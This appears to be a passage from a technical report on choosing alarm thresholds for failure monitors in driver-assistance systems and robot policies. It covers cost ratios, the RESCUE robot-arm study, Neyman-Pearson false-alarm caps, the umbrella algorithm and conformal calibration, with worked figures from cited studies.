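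Ordinary cars with driver assistance show how much the consequences of a false alarm vary. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers a four-year investigation of about 695,000 Tesla cars that sometimes slowed for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control was on. NHTSA had about 25,900 reports and identified no crashes. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds on a fast road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA closed the investigation citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but stated that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints are a poor sample of events, but drivers are more likely to report a crash than a brief slowdown, so the absence of crashes is some evidence that the hazard is low.

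False emergency braking in Honda cars looks more serious. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA was investigating around 3 million of them, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries for about 295,000 cars of two other Honda models.

A single value of C_false describes automatic braking badly. A moderate slowdown does little harm when a driver is ready to override it, while a hard stop with a motorcycle close behind may do almost as much harm as the hazard it was meant to avoid. A system that tracks the traffic behind it could adjust C_false from moment to moment. If C_false rises tenfold when something is following closely, the required likelihood ratio also rises tenfold. Milder fallbacks reduce C_false directly.

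### Measuring phantom and missed objects separately

Crash records are too sparse to estimate how serious individual errors are. Kaul and colleagues, whose severity thresholds appeared earlier, estimate how much driving effort each error would demand. They use one measure for objects the system falsely detects and another for real objects it misses.

For a phantom object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each frame to avoid hitting it. With a closing speed of v, a distance of R and a reaction time of t, the required deceleration is

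a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

A car traveling at 8 m/s toward a stationary phantom obstacle 25 meters ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would need to brake at 1.4 m/s². False Speed Reduction multiplies the average required braking by the time the phantom lasts. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom lasted 19 seconds. The required braking was mild, never exceeding 1.6 m/s², but the total unnecessary speed reduction was 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h.

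For a missed object, Maximum Deceleration Rate is the highest braking demand at any moment during the miss. It uses the peak because a miss is most dangerous at its worst instant, whereas a phantom object does harm for as long as it lasts and so needs a different measure. In one case, a vehicle in the car's own lane went undetected for about 16 seconds, and the braking demand peaked at 2.4 m/s².

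Ranking systems by the number of their errors can give a different order from ranking them by the braking those errors cause. On nuScenes cars, AB3DMOT produced 36,239 phantoms and CenterPoint produced 40,172. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer or demanded more braking, so their total False Speed Reduction was 60,242 m/s, against 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. BEVFusion, which combines LiDAR with cameras, had a total of 4,723 m/s, but it missed more cars than AB3DMOT (3,865 against 3,252), and its misses had a higher summed peak braking demand (9,766 against 7,550 m/s²). Choosing between AB3DMOT and BEVFusion requires deciding how much unnecessary braking is as bad as a given amount of emergency braking. The two measures don't determine this, and their units differ.

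These measures also describe how much braking an error would demand, rather than what a real car would do. The worst nuScenes phantom scored 200 m/s, which is faster than any road car travels. The calculation uses the recorded speed in every frame and never lets the car slow down, so the maximum braking of 10 m/s² added up over the whole 20-second scene. The collision check does not use lanes or maps, so roughly 90% of the missed cars with a high braking demand were off the car's path. The measures also need labels showing what was there, so a monitor cannot compute them while the car is driving, but they are useful beforehand for sorting the errors in a test set into rough cost groups.

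### RESCUE and the break-even false-alarm rate

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete test of alarms by their costs. It used simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In this study, a hazard is an attempt that will fail, and all rates are per episode. The results don't directly apply to road vehicles, but the method would.

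The researchers ran 1,562 episodes, of which 262 failed, and saved the full state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps. From these saved states they simulated 128,340 branches. In each branch, they either let the policy continue or ran a fixed recovery routine in which the robot pauses, releases anything it is holding, pulls back and tries again.

C_miss depends on what an alarm could still achieve, which the branches measure. For OpenVLA-OFT on the main benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, only 14 of 66 failed episodes contained a saved moment from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. Making the recovery routine available as well raised that count to 34. But the routine did not change the count for pi-0.5, and it lowered the count for deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The last moment at which recovery was still possible came at a median of step 64 out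 of 220. One monitor, which measures how long the robot's hand has stayed nearly still, raised its alarms on failures at step 133 on average.

A second fallback is to stop, reset the scene and start again. The researchers did not simulate this one, since its cost follows from ordinary logs. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and priced time so that a typical successful episode costs 0.1. All the failures ran until the 220-step limit, so stopping one early saves the remaining time. Stopping an episode that would have succeeded costs a reset and a fresh attempt, less the time that finishing would have taken. In the notation used here, the false-alarm rate at which the monitor merely breaks even with never intervening is

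F* = [π / (1 − π)] × D × S / X

S = c × (T_fail − t_alarm)

X = 1 + c × (t_false − T_success) + C_never

S is the cost saved on each failure caught, X is the cost of each false alarm, and c is the cost of one time step. Failed episodes end at step T_fail, and the monitor catches them at step t_alarm. When the monitor interrupts an episode that would have succeeded, t_false is the step of the alarm and T_success is the step at which the episode would have finished. C_never is the expected cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes. The formula is the same as the earlier test on D / F, with S in place of C_miss and X in place of C_false.

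The published inputs for the monitor of hand movement reproduce the published results:

| | OpenVLA-OFT | pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence π | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Detection rate D | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Price per step c | 0.1 / 97 | 0.1 / 112 |
| T_fail and t_alarm | 220 and 133.0 | 220 and 129.3 |
| t_false and T_success | 61.9 and 116.0 | 62.7 and 128.87 |
| C_never | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
| Saved per failure caught, S | 0.090 | 0.081 |
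| Cost per false alarm, X | 1.241 | 1.196 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate F* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the odds of failure are 0.159 and the saving per failure is 87 steps at 0.00103 each, or 0.0897. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241, or 1.01%. The threshold was set on validation data to give a 5% false-alarm rate, which was already about five times too high, and it gave 7.25% on new episodes. Using the monitor cost 0.0835 resets more per completed task than never intervening, an increase of 28%.

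The cause is the ratio of S to X. A false alarm loses almost 14 times as much as catching a failure saves, so stopping helps on average only when the probability of failure is above 93%. Even an ideal monitor that recognized every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for pi-0.5.

Other monitors did no better. Across 15 combinations of monitor type and episode set, none showed a lower cost than never intervening, even though five conventional measures of detection and timing favored the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. The combinations overlap, so they are not 15 independent failures. Stopping every OpenVLA-OFT episode still running at step 168 raised the cost by only 0.0038 resets over never intervening, far less than the hand-movement monitor did.

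Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then chose thresholds on validation data to minimize cost, as this section recommends. Five of the eight pairings of a monitor with a fallback got thresholds so high that they never raised an alarm on new episodes, and none of the other three showed a clear saving. Never raising an alarm is a legitimate result of the expected-cost rule when no part of the monitor's operating curve is steep enough for the costs, as with TRIM in the earlier example.

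When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT so that it failed more often, a monitor that reads the policy's internal activations did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per task, at a failure prevalence of 34%. Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a saving on the two main benchmarks.

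### RESCUE's formula when failures are rare

A failure prevalence of 11% to 14% is high for a system in service. At 0.1%, with the hand-movement monitor otherwise unchanged, the odds of failure fall to 0.001. C_never, which is the average running cost of an attempt plus π, all divided by 1 − π, also falls from 0.297 to about 0.103 because fewer attempts need repeating. The lower C_never reduces the cost of a false alarm from 1.241 to 1.048. The break-even rate is then 0.0075%, or one false alarm in about 13,000 successful episodes, compared with 0.0064% if C_never had kept its old value. For the ideal monitor, the break-even rate is about 0.022%.

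These figures assume that a failure only wastes time and never breaks anything or hurts anyone, which is true of few real hazards. The researchers chose the costs rather than measuring them on a working robot. They varied the cost assigned to time from half its original value to five times it, and the hand-movement monitor always did worse than never intervening. But they did not include a cost for damage, which can quickly change the result. Suppose each failure also does damage unless the monitor catches it. At the original prevalence, damage equivalent to 0.6 resets per failure would be enough for the monitor to break even at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the damage would have to equal about 94 resets, which a broken gripper might exceed but a dropped block would not.

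RESCUE is therefore weak evidence that monitors are useless, but much stronger evidence that detection scores cannot show whether they are. Its formula needs only logs and stated costs for misses and false alarms, so a developer can apply it to another system before choosing a threshold.

### Can anyone defend a cost ratio?

The harms that matter most are injuries and deaths, and people disagree about how to weigh them. They disagree even about how serious known events are. Zoox told NHTSA that neither of its two braking problems presented an unreasonable risk, given their low severity and likelihood, and then filed a recall in light of the regulator's position. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise also rejected NHTSA's conclusion that a recall was needed, but agreed to one to resolve the matter. If a company and its regulator cannot agree after reviewing the same crashes, a developer's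 estimate that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm deserves little deference.

Expected cost also treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to a large number of minor harms. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, a hazard that occurs once in 100 million cases warrants an alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 10,000. Few monitors could produce evidence that strong, so almost every such hazard would go undetected. A developer can assign disasters a higher cost, but must again justify the number. Adding up costs also hides who bears them, since misses can injure pedestrians while false alarms can injure a motorcyclist behind the car.

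The usual reply is that every threshold implies a cost ratio, so the question can't be avoided. Moving TRIM from 90% to 95% detection raises its false-alarm rate from 64.2% to 75.9%. At one hazard per 10,000 frames, the change catches five more hazards in a million frames and adds about 117,000 false alarms. Anyone who prefers the 95% setting is implicitly accepting about 23,400 more false alarms for each additional hazard caught.

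This reply is correct, but it shows only that a ratio exists, not which ratio is right or that people must agree on one before they can agree on a threshold. The ratio is most useful as a check. A developer can calculate the best threshold for every ratio that the people affected might reasonably defend. If the monitor does better than never raising an alarm across that whole range, people disagree only about where to set the threshold. If it does better only at the extreme end, the developer needs a better monitor or a less harmful fallback. If people can't agree on a range, a cap on the false-alarm rate may be easier to negotiate, and the same arithmetic will give the ratio that the cap implies.

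## Capping the false-alarm rate with the Neyman-Pearson method

A cap replaces the two costs with a single number, α, the largest share of ordinary cases that may trigger an alarm. Among all the rules that respect the cap, the developer wants the one that catches the most hazards. With detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, the problem is:

maximize D subject to F ≤ α

Radar engineers have long set thresholds this way, and the method suits any harm that is hard to quantify exactly. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of medical screening, where an error can cause anxiety and pain.

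### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best rule

In a 1933 lemma, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that the best rule raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant c, chosen so that F equals α. If many inputs have a ratio of exactly c, the rule raises an alarm on a random share of them so that F still reaches α, as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains.

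The best rule under a false-alarm cap alarms on the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios, adding inputs until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. Suppose a flickering box appears in 1% of ordinary frames and 30% of hazards, while a large shadow appears in another 1% of ordinary frames and 10% of hazards. With a cap of 1%, a monitor can alarm on only one of these signs. The likelihood ratio is 30 for flicker and 10 for shadows, so alarming on flicker catches three times as many hazards with the same number of false alarms.

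The proof is short. Let A be the set of inputs on which the likelihood-ratio rule alarms, and B the set for any rival that respects the cap. Inputs in A but not in B have ratios of at least c, and inputs in B but not in A have ratios of at most c. Adding up the hazards on each side gives

D(A) − D(B) ≥ c × [F(A) − F(B)] ≥ 0

The last step holds because F(A) equals α and F(B) is no larger. The rival therefore can't catch more hazards.

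A real monitor has only a trained score, not the true likelihood ratio. If the score always rises with the ratio, a threshold on the score gives the same rule as a threshold on the ratio. If it doesn't, the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the cap is still the best one for that score, but a better score could catch more hazards.

### The cost ratio behind a cap

Prevalence appears nowhere in this problem, because F depends only on ordinary cases. A developer can therefore set the threshold with no hazard examples at all and without knowing how rare hazards are. The expected-cost rule also puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but its threshold moves with the prevalence π. Setting the two thresholds equal gives the cost ratio that a cap implies:

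C_miss / C_false = (1 − π) / (π × c)

The table applies this to the simulated monitor from the previous section, whose average hazard scores three standard deviations above its average ordinary case.

| Cap α | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio c | Implied cost ratio at 1 hazard in 1,000 | Implied cost ratio at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 1.5 | 650 to 1 | 65,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 75% | 12 | 84 to 1 | 8,400 to 1 |
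| 0.1% | 46% | 118 | 8.5 to 1 | 850 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 778 | 1.3 to 1 | 130 to 1 |

A developer who keeps a 1% cap while hazards become a hundred times rarer is in effect treating each miss as a hundred times worse, so the method's independence from prevalence is convenient but not neutral. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this link between caps and the weight given to each type of error to handle more than two classes.

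One way to choose α is to start from how many false alarms an hour people or the fallback can tolerate. At two frames per second, an hour contains 7,200 frames, so a 1% cap allows about 72 false-alarm frames an hour. Allowing only one an hour requires a cap of about 0.014%.

### Why matching the observed rate breaks the cap

Scoring a sample of ordinary cases and picking the lowest threshold that at most a share α of them exceed often fails to keep the true false-alarm rate below α. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this procedure with a 5% cap on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them ordinary. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five subsets of the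 ordinary cases, did no better.

The failure comes from sampling error. The threshold that exactly 5% of the sample exceeds is about equally likely to be higher or lower than the one that 5% of all ordinary cases exceed. A separate test set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Tong and colleagues chose thresholds from ROC curves measured on fresh data, every threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the cap on those data, but the true rate was above the cap for about 30% of them.

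With 500 ordinary cases, the true rate is usually within about a percentage point of a 5% cap, which may not matter much. The relative error is larger for the small caps that rare hazards require. If a developer has 5,000 ordinary cases and wants a cap of 0.1%, this procedure sets the threshold so that five cases score above it. The true rate then exceeds the cap 62% of the time, and its 95% range is about 0.04% to 0.23%.

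In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to methods that respect the cap only on average, because a particular threshold may still have about an even chance of breaking it. Basic conformal prediction offers this kind of average guarantee. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that, on molecular data, neural classifiers not calibrated for the cap could break it in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments.

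### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues instead let the developer choose a second number, δ, the acceptable probability that the threshold breaks the cap. A δ of zero isn't a realistic goal: according to *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification*, no classifier that converges to the ideal rule can guarantee the cap with a finite sample. Their "umbrella algorithm" works with any score:

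1. Hold out n ordinary cases that played no part in training the score. Tong and colleagues train on half of the ordinary cases plus all the hazards, and hold out the other half.
2. Score the held-out cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k from 1 to n, calculate the violation probability v(k), the sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n.
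4. Find the lowest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all ordinary cases exceed. A threshold set at the k-th lowest held-out score breaks the cap only if it lies below q, which requires at least k of the n held-out scores to lie below q. Each does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution, and the sum v(k) is the probability that this number is at least k. This holds for any score distribution. If the score is continuous, v(k) is the exact probability of breaking the cap, and ties can only lower that probability.

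With 500 held-out cases and α = δ = 5%, the algorithm picks rank 484, which leaves 16 cases above the threshold. At that rank, v(k) is 3.4%; at rank 483 it would be 5.6%, slightly above δ. The simple procedure would leave 25 cases above the threshold and break the cap about 55% of the time.

This caution reduces detections, especially when the sample is small. The next table uses the scores from Tong and colleagues' simulation, in which the average score for hazards is two standard deviations above the average for ordinary cases. The last two columns give medians over repeated samples.

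| Held-out ordinary cases | Cases left above the threshold | True false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.3% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 224 | 4.5% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 5% of them | 5% | 64% |

The first row is the smallest sample that works. The most cautious threshold available is the highest held-out score, with k = n, and its violation probability is (1 − α)^n. The algorithm therefore needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

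n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 5%, the formula gives a minimum of 59 cases. If δ stays at 5%, the minimum is roughly 3/α, so it rises to 299 for α = 1% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%. The formula gives 29 for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 45 for α = 5% and δ = 10%, but the article swaps these two results.

A threshold based on a sample of the minimum size is unreliable, because a single odd scan can determine it. Even the minimum can be hard to reach when hazards are rare. It takes about 33,000 ordinary cases to certify the false-alarm rate of 1 in 11,000 calculated earlier for a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

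The ordinary examples used to set the threshold must also be independent, and neighboring video frames are not. TRIM's test set has 5,101 ordinary frames, which would support a cap as low as 0.06% if the frames were independent. But they come from only 150 scenes, and a difficult scene can produce 40 high scores in a row. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking the work of AI agents step by step, avoids this by keeping only the highest score from each run and setting the threshold on those scores. The cap then applies to whole runs. With this method, even if all 150 of TRIM's scenes had been free of hazards, they would support no cap below 2% per scene at δ = 5%.

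### When ordinary cases run short

A developer can use fewer cases by assuming something about the distribution of the scores. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, assume that the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that both classes have the same covariance. A weighted sum of the inputs is then Gaussian too, and the ideal threshold is the mean score of ordinary cases plus a known number of standard deviations, 1.645 for a 5% cap. If they used the sample's mean and standard deviation, the false-alarm rate would exceed the cap too often, so they replace both with upper limits that are probably above the true values. Their method has no minimum number of held-out cases. They intended it for data such as a lung-cancer set with only 31 patients in the class whose error rate needed a cap, where the umbrella algorithm would need 59.

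*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) saves data in another way, by not splitting off ordinary cases to set the threshold.

The Gaussian assumption is least reliable for small caps, because the threshold then depends on the extreme tail. For a cap of 0.1%, the assumption puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about 0.6% of ordinary cases exceed that threshold, six times the cap. A plot of a few hundred scores might not show the difference.

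Extreme value theory makes a weaker assumption by modeling only the tail. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the scores look like. This distribution has a scale β and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The developer picks u, fits β and ξ to the n_u scores above it, and calculates the threshold for the desired cap. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82 Quasar* (2026) gives the formula for a sample of N scores:

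t = u + (β / ξ) × [(N × α / n_u)^(−ξ) − 1]

With 2,000 ordinary scores, 40 of them above u = 4, and fitted values of β = 0.5 and ξ = 0.1, the threshold for a false-alarm cap of 0.01% is 7.5. The umbrella algorithm would need almost 30,000 cases for the same cap at δ = 5%. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes how Siffer and colleagues (2017) extended the method to streaming data, including streams whose average level drifts.

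The saving depends on the tail keeping the same shape beyond the data. With 40 scores in the fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, so the true value could easily be 0.3. The threshold of 7.5 would then give a false-alarm rate of 0.046%, nearly five times the cap. Lowering u brings more scores into the fit but may include some that don't belong to the tail. The quasar study tested the effect of u by moving it between the 90th and 98th percentiles and found that the threshold barely changed. But the study's target was 1% of 9,104 quasars, a rate that could have been read directly from the data.

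There is little evidence for much smaller rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested thresholds from a fitted tail at 1% and 0.1%, but says it did not test rates below 1/N, which are the main reason to fit a tail. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) reports that the fit failed for some detection methods. The closest application to a perception monitor is camera inspection of railway track. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) warns that changes in lighting and viewpoint make the false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold vary widely. Because lighting affects the scores, a tail fitted to daytime scores can't show how high they go at night.

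### Hazards hidden among the ordinary cases

Calibration data can also contain labeling errors. If annotators overlook a pedestrian whom the detector also missed, the frame enters the calibration set as ordinary, probably with a high score. Such frames raise the threshold, so the false-alarm rate stays under the cap, but the monitor misses more hazards than it would with correct labels.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the bell curves from the last table. If 15% of the cases labeled ordinary are really hazards, the threshold that 5% of cases with that label exceed rises from 1.645 to 2.52. The true false-alarm rate falls to 0.6%, and the detection rate drops from 64% to 30%. Far less contamination can matter when the cap is small. With a cap of 0.1%, one mislabeled hazard per 1,000 calibration cases could account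 for all the alarms the cap allows if the monitor gives hazards high scores.

Their correction estimates how far the labeled false-alarm rate overstates the true one. Let m₀ be the share of cases labeled ordinary that really are ordinary, and m₁ the share of cases labeled hazards that are really ordinary. At any threshold, the overstatement is

(1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁) × (share of labeled hazards above the threshold − share of labeled ordinary cases above it)

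The algorithm takes an upper limit on the labeled false-alarm rate at each rank, subtracts this estimate, and picks the lowest rank where the result is at most α. Computing the estimate requires extra held-out data from both classes.

Nobody knows m₀ and m₁ exactly, and the direction of the error is important. In one simulation, 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, with 2,000 training cases per class and α = δ = 10%. Yao and colleagues ran it with different assumptions about the label noise:

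| Label noise assumed | How often the threshold broke the cap | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27% |
| 3% (too low) | 0.5% | 23% |
| 5% (correct) | 9% | 20% |
| 7% (too high) | 46% | 17% |

Underestimating the noise still reduces misses and keeps the false-alarm rate under the cap, but a small overestimate pushes the rate over the cap in almost half of the runs. Even estimates that are right on average fail, because they are too high about half the time. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for a noise level they are confident the data exceed.

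The correction is harder to use for rare hazards because it requires enough labeled hazards to estimate how many score above each threshold. It also assumes that mislabeled hazards resemble the other hazards, but annotators are more likely to overlook a distant or half-hidden pedestrian than one in plain view. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring calibration frames by hand may be a better use of time, since these frames determine the threshold.

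### A cap applied to hidden vehicles

*Evidence of Absence*, the August 2026 study of acoustic warnings, shows how a cap on false alarms can affect a driver. It uses a roof-mounted array of 56 microphones to detect vehicles hidden behind buildings at blind junctions. A hazard is an approaching vehicle that is not yet visible, and the fallback is a warning to the driver. The score rises when the array picks up the sound of an approaching vehicle but the camera shows no vehicle where one would be expected.

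The main test used 83 recordings made from a stationary car at five junctions, 42 with a hidden vehicle approaching and 41 without. The researchers split the recordings into five groups. For each group in turn, they used the other four to find the lowest threshold that gave false alarms in at most 2% of short time windows. Because this procedure caps only the observed false-alarm rate, it lacks the umbrella algorithm's guarantee about the true rate.

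| Method | Hidden vehicles detected | Average warning before the vehicle is visible | False alarms per hazard-free hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier acoustic detector | 100% | 2.29 s | 350 |
| Same detector, alarm only if the signal persists | 88% | 1.88 s | 185 |
| New method, 5% cap | 93% | 2.15 s | 262 |
| New method, 2% cap | 88% | 1.69 s | 107 |

A 2% cap still allows frequent false alarms because the system processes a new window every 0.1 seconds. That is 36,000 windows an hour, and 2% of them is 720. Consecutive windows often belong to the same alarm, so the number of separate alarms was lower, at 107 an hour, or one every 34 seconds. Tightening the cap to 1% reduced this only to 58 an hour.

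The figure of 107 false alarms an hour is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19 to 214. The hazard-free recordings last just over six minutes in total, so it represents only about 11 alarms, compared with 19 for the persistent version of the earlier detector. Even a system with no false alarms in those six minutes could have a true rate as high as 29 an hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one an hour would take at least three hours of hazard-free audio with no alarms.

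The researchers then tested the system at a junction that was new to it. They first kept the sound classifier fixed, set the threshold using four junctions and applied it to the fifth. Detection was 86%, with 97 false alarms an hour, nearly the same as before. But the classifier's training data had included other recordings from the fifth junction. When the researchers retrained it without them, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. The results also varied widely between junctions. The system caught all 8 approaching vehicles at one and all 11 at another, but only 1 of 6 at a third. The threshold transferred to a new junction only when the classifier's scores meant the same thing there as at the other junctions.

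Detecting hidden vehicles was even harder from a moving car. On 59 recordings made while the car drove toward the junction, its own noise lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.56. The threshold set for a 2% cap on the false-alarm rate caught only 29% of the hidden vehicles. The earlier detector's rule still caught 97%, but it raised about 1,660 false alarms an hour.

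## Calibrating the false-alarm rate with conformal prediction

The umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 ordinary cases to hold a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. Split conformal calibration needs only 19 for the same cap, because its guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Many recent monitors of robot policies use split conformal calibration. The five 2026 studies in this section all concern robot arms, not road vehicles.

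### The rank argument

Like the umbrella algorithm, the method scores n held-out ordinary cases, the calibration set, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. Only the choice of rank differs. For a cap α, it is

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 99 cases and α = 5%, k is 95, which leaves four calibration scores above the threshold.

To see why this works, add one new ordinary case and rank all n + 1 scores together. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, which gives

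probability of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1) × (1 − α). In the example, the probability is 5/100, or exactly 5%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to establish that all ranks are equally likely. It assumes nothing else about the scores, so their distribution can have any shape. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. The condition usually fails when the calibration cases come from summer and the new case comes from winter. It also fails if the developer trained the score on the calibration cases, because those cases would then tend to score lower than new ones.

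Since k can't be larger than n, the smallest cap the method can guarantee is α = 1/(n + 1). A 5% cap therefore requires at least 19 cases, a 1% cap 99 and a 0.1% cap 999. With fewer cases, the only threshold guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate within the cap is one that never raises an alarm.

### One score per episode

Neighboring scores within a run are too alike to be exchangeable, but whole runs can be. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the highest smoothed score from each run, much as E-valuator does. The study's two-armed robot handles data-center cables under a technician's remote control.

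A run's highest score is the right one to calibrate on, because the monitor raises at least one alarm during the run exactly when that score exceeds the threshold. The rank argument therefore limits the chance of any false alarm in a new successful run. Capping the false-alarm rate at each time step would not do this, because a run has many chances for a false alarm. The monitor can still raise the alarm as soon as a score crosses the threshold, without waiting for the run to end.

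The developer still has to choose the episode length. If a car's episodes were 20-second scenes, like those in nuScenes, a 5% cap would allow false alarms in nine scenes per hour.

### A threshold from 19 surgical runs

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used the smallest sample that allows a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate. They monitored a surgical robot on four practice tasks, two in simulation and two on real hardware with synthetic tissue. A neural network learned from successful human demonstrations how the camera view normally changes over four time steps, given the robot's commands. The monitor's score is high when the view changes in a way that is unlikely according to the network.

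A hazard in this study is a run that fails, for example because the robot drops a needle. The test set had 320 failed runs. The robot's policy failed on its own in 90 of them, and the researchers caused the other 230 failures by disturbing the scene, the cameras or the robot.

For each task, the researchers took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs. With n = 19 and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of these 19 scores. They set separate thresholds for a camera on the robot's wrist and for a fixed camera. On 80 new successful runs, the wrist-camera monitor raised two false alarms (2.5%), and it detected 95.6% of the failures. The fixed-camera monitor raised none and detected 46.2% of the failures.

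Two false alarms in 80 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 8.7%. When Huang and colleagues trained the monitor four times from different random starting points, the wrist camera's false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. That average is a better estimate of what another developer should expect than the main version's 2.5%.

### What 5% means for a single threshold

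The false-alarm rate given by the rank argument is an average over both possible sets of calibration runs and new runs. But a developer draws one set of calibration runs and keeps using the resulting threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among 19 calibration runs, its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% when none of those runs falls in the highest-scoring 5% of ordinary runs. If the runs are independent, this happens with probability 0.95^19, or about 38%.

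The same calculation gives a 14% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%. Half of all such thresholds have a true rate below 3.6%, and a minority with much higher rates raise the average to 5%. With 59 runs, the umbrella algorithm's minimum, the chance that setting the threshold at the maximum gives a true rate above the 5% cap falls to 4.8%. But the threshold is stricter, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

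The table shows how more data affects the conformal threshold for a 5% cap. The last column gives the value that the true false-alarm rate would exceed for one threshold in 20.

| Method | Ordinary runs | Rank of the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Rate exceeded by 1 threshold in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 19 | 19 | 38% | 14.6% |
| Conformal | 59 | 57 | 43% | 10.3% |
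| Conformal | 199 | 190 | 46% | 7.8% |
| Conformal | 999 | 950 | 48% | 6.2% |
| Umbrella | 59 | 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% |

With more calibration runs, the true false-alarm rate under a conformal threshold exceeds the cap slightly more often, but by much less. With 999 runs, the excess is usually small enough to ignore, while with 19, the true rate could be three times the cap.

An average guarantee suits a developer who calibrates many monitors separately, since the good and bad thresholds roughly cancel out. It is less suitable for a fleet of vehicles that share one threshold, because an unlucky calibration set would affect every vehicle.

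When failures are rare, the false-alarm cap needs to be much lower than 5%. If one run in 1,000 failed and the monitor detected 95.6% of failures, the cap would have to be about 0.1% per run for half the alarms to be real. Calibrating to that cap takes at least 1,044 successful runs with the conformal method, and about 3,130 for 95% confidence that the threshold meets it.

### Thresholds that change during an episode

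A single threshold has to be above the highest score in almost every successful run, so it can miss a smaller but unusual rise at a quiet moment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that varies with time for this reason. Its monitor reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action policy, and the monitor's scores naturally change as a task progresses.

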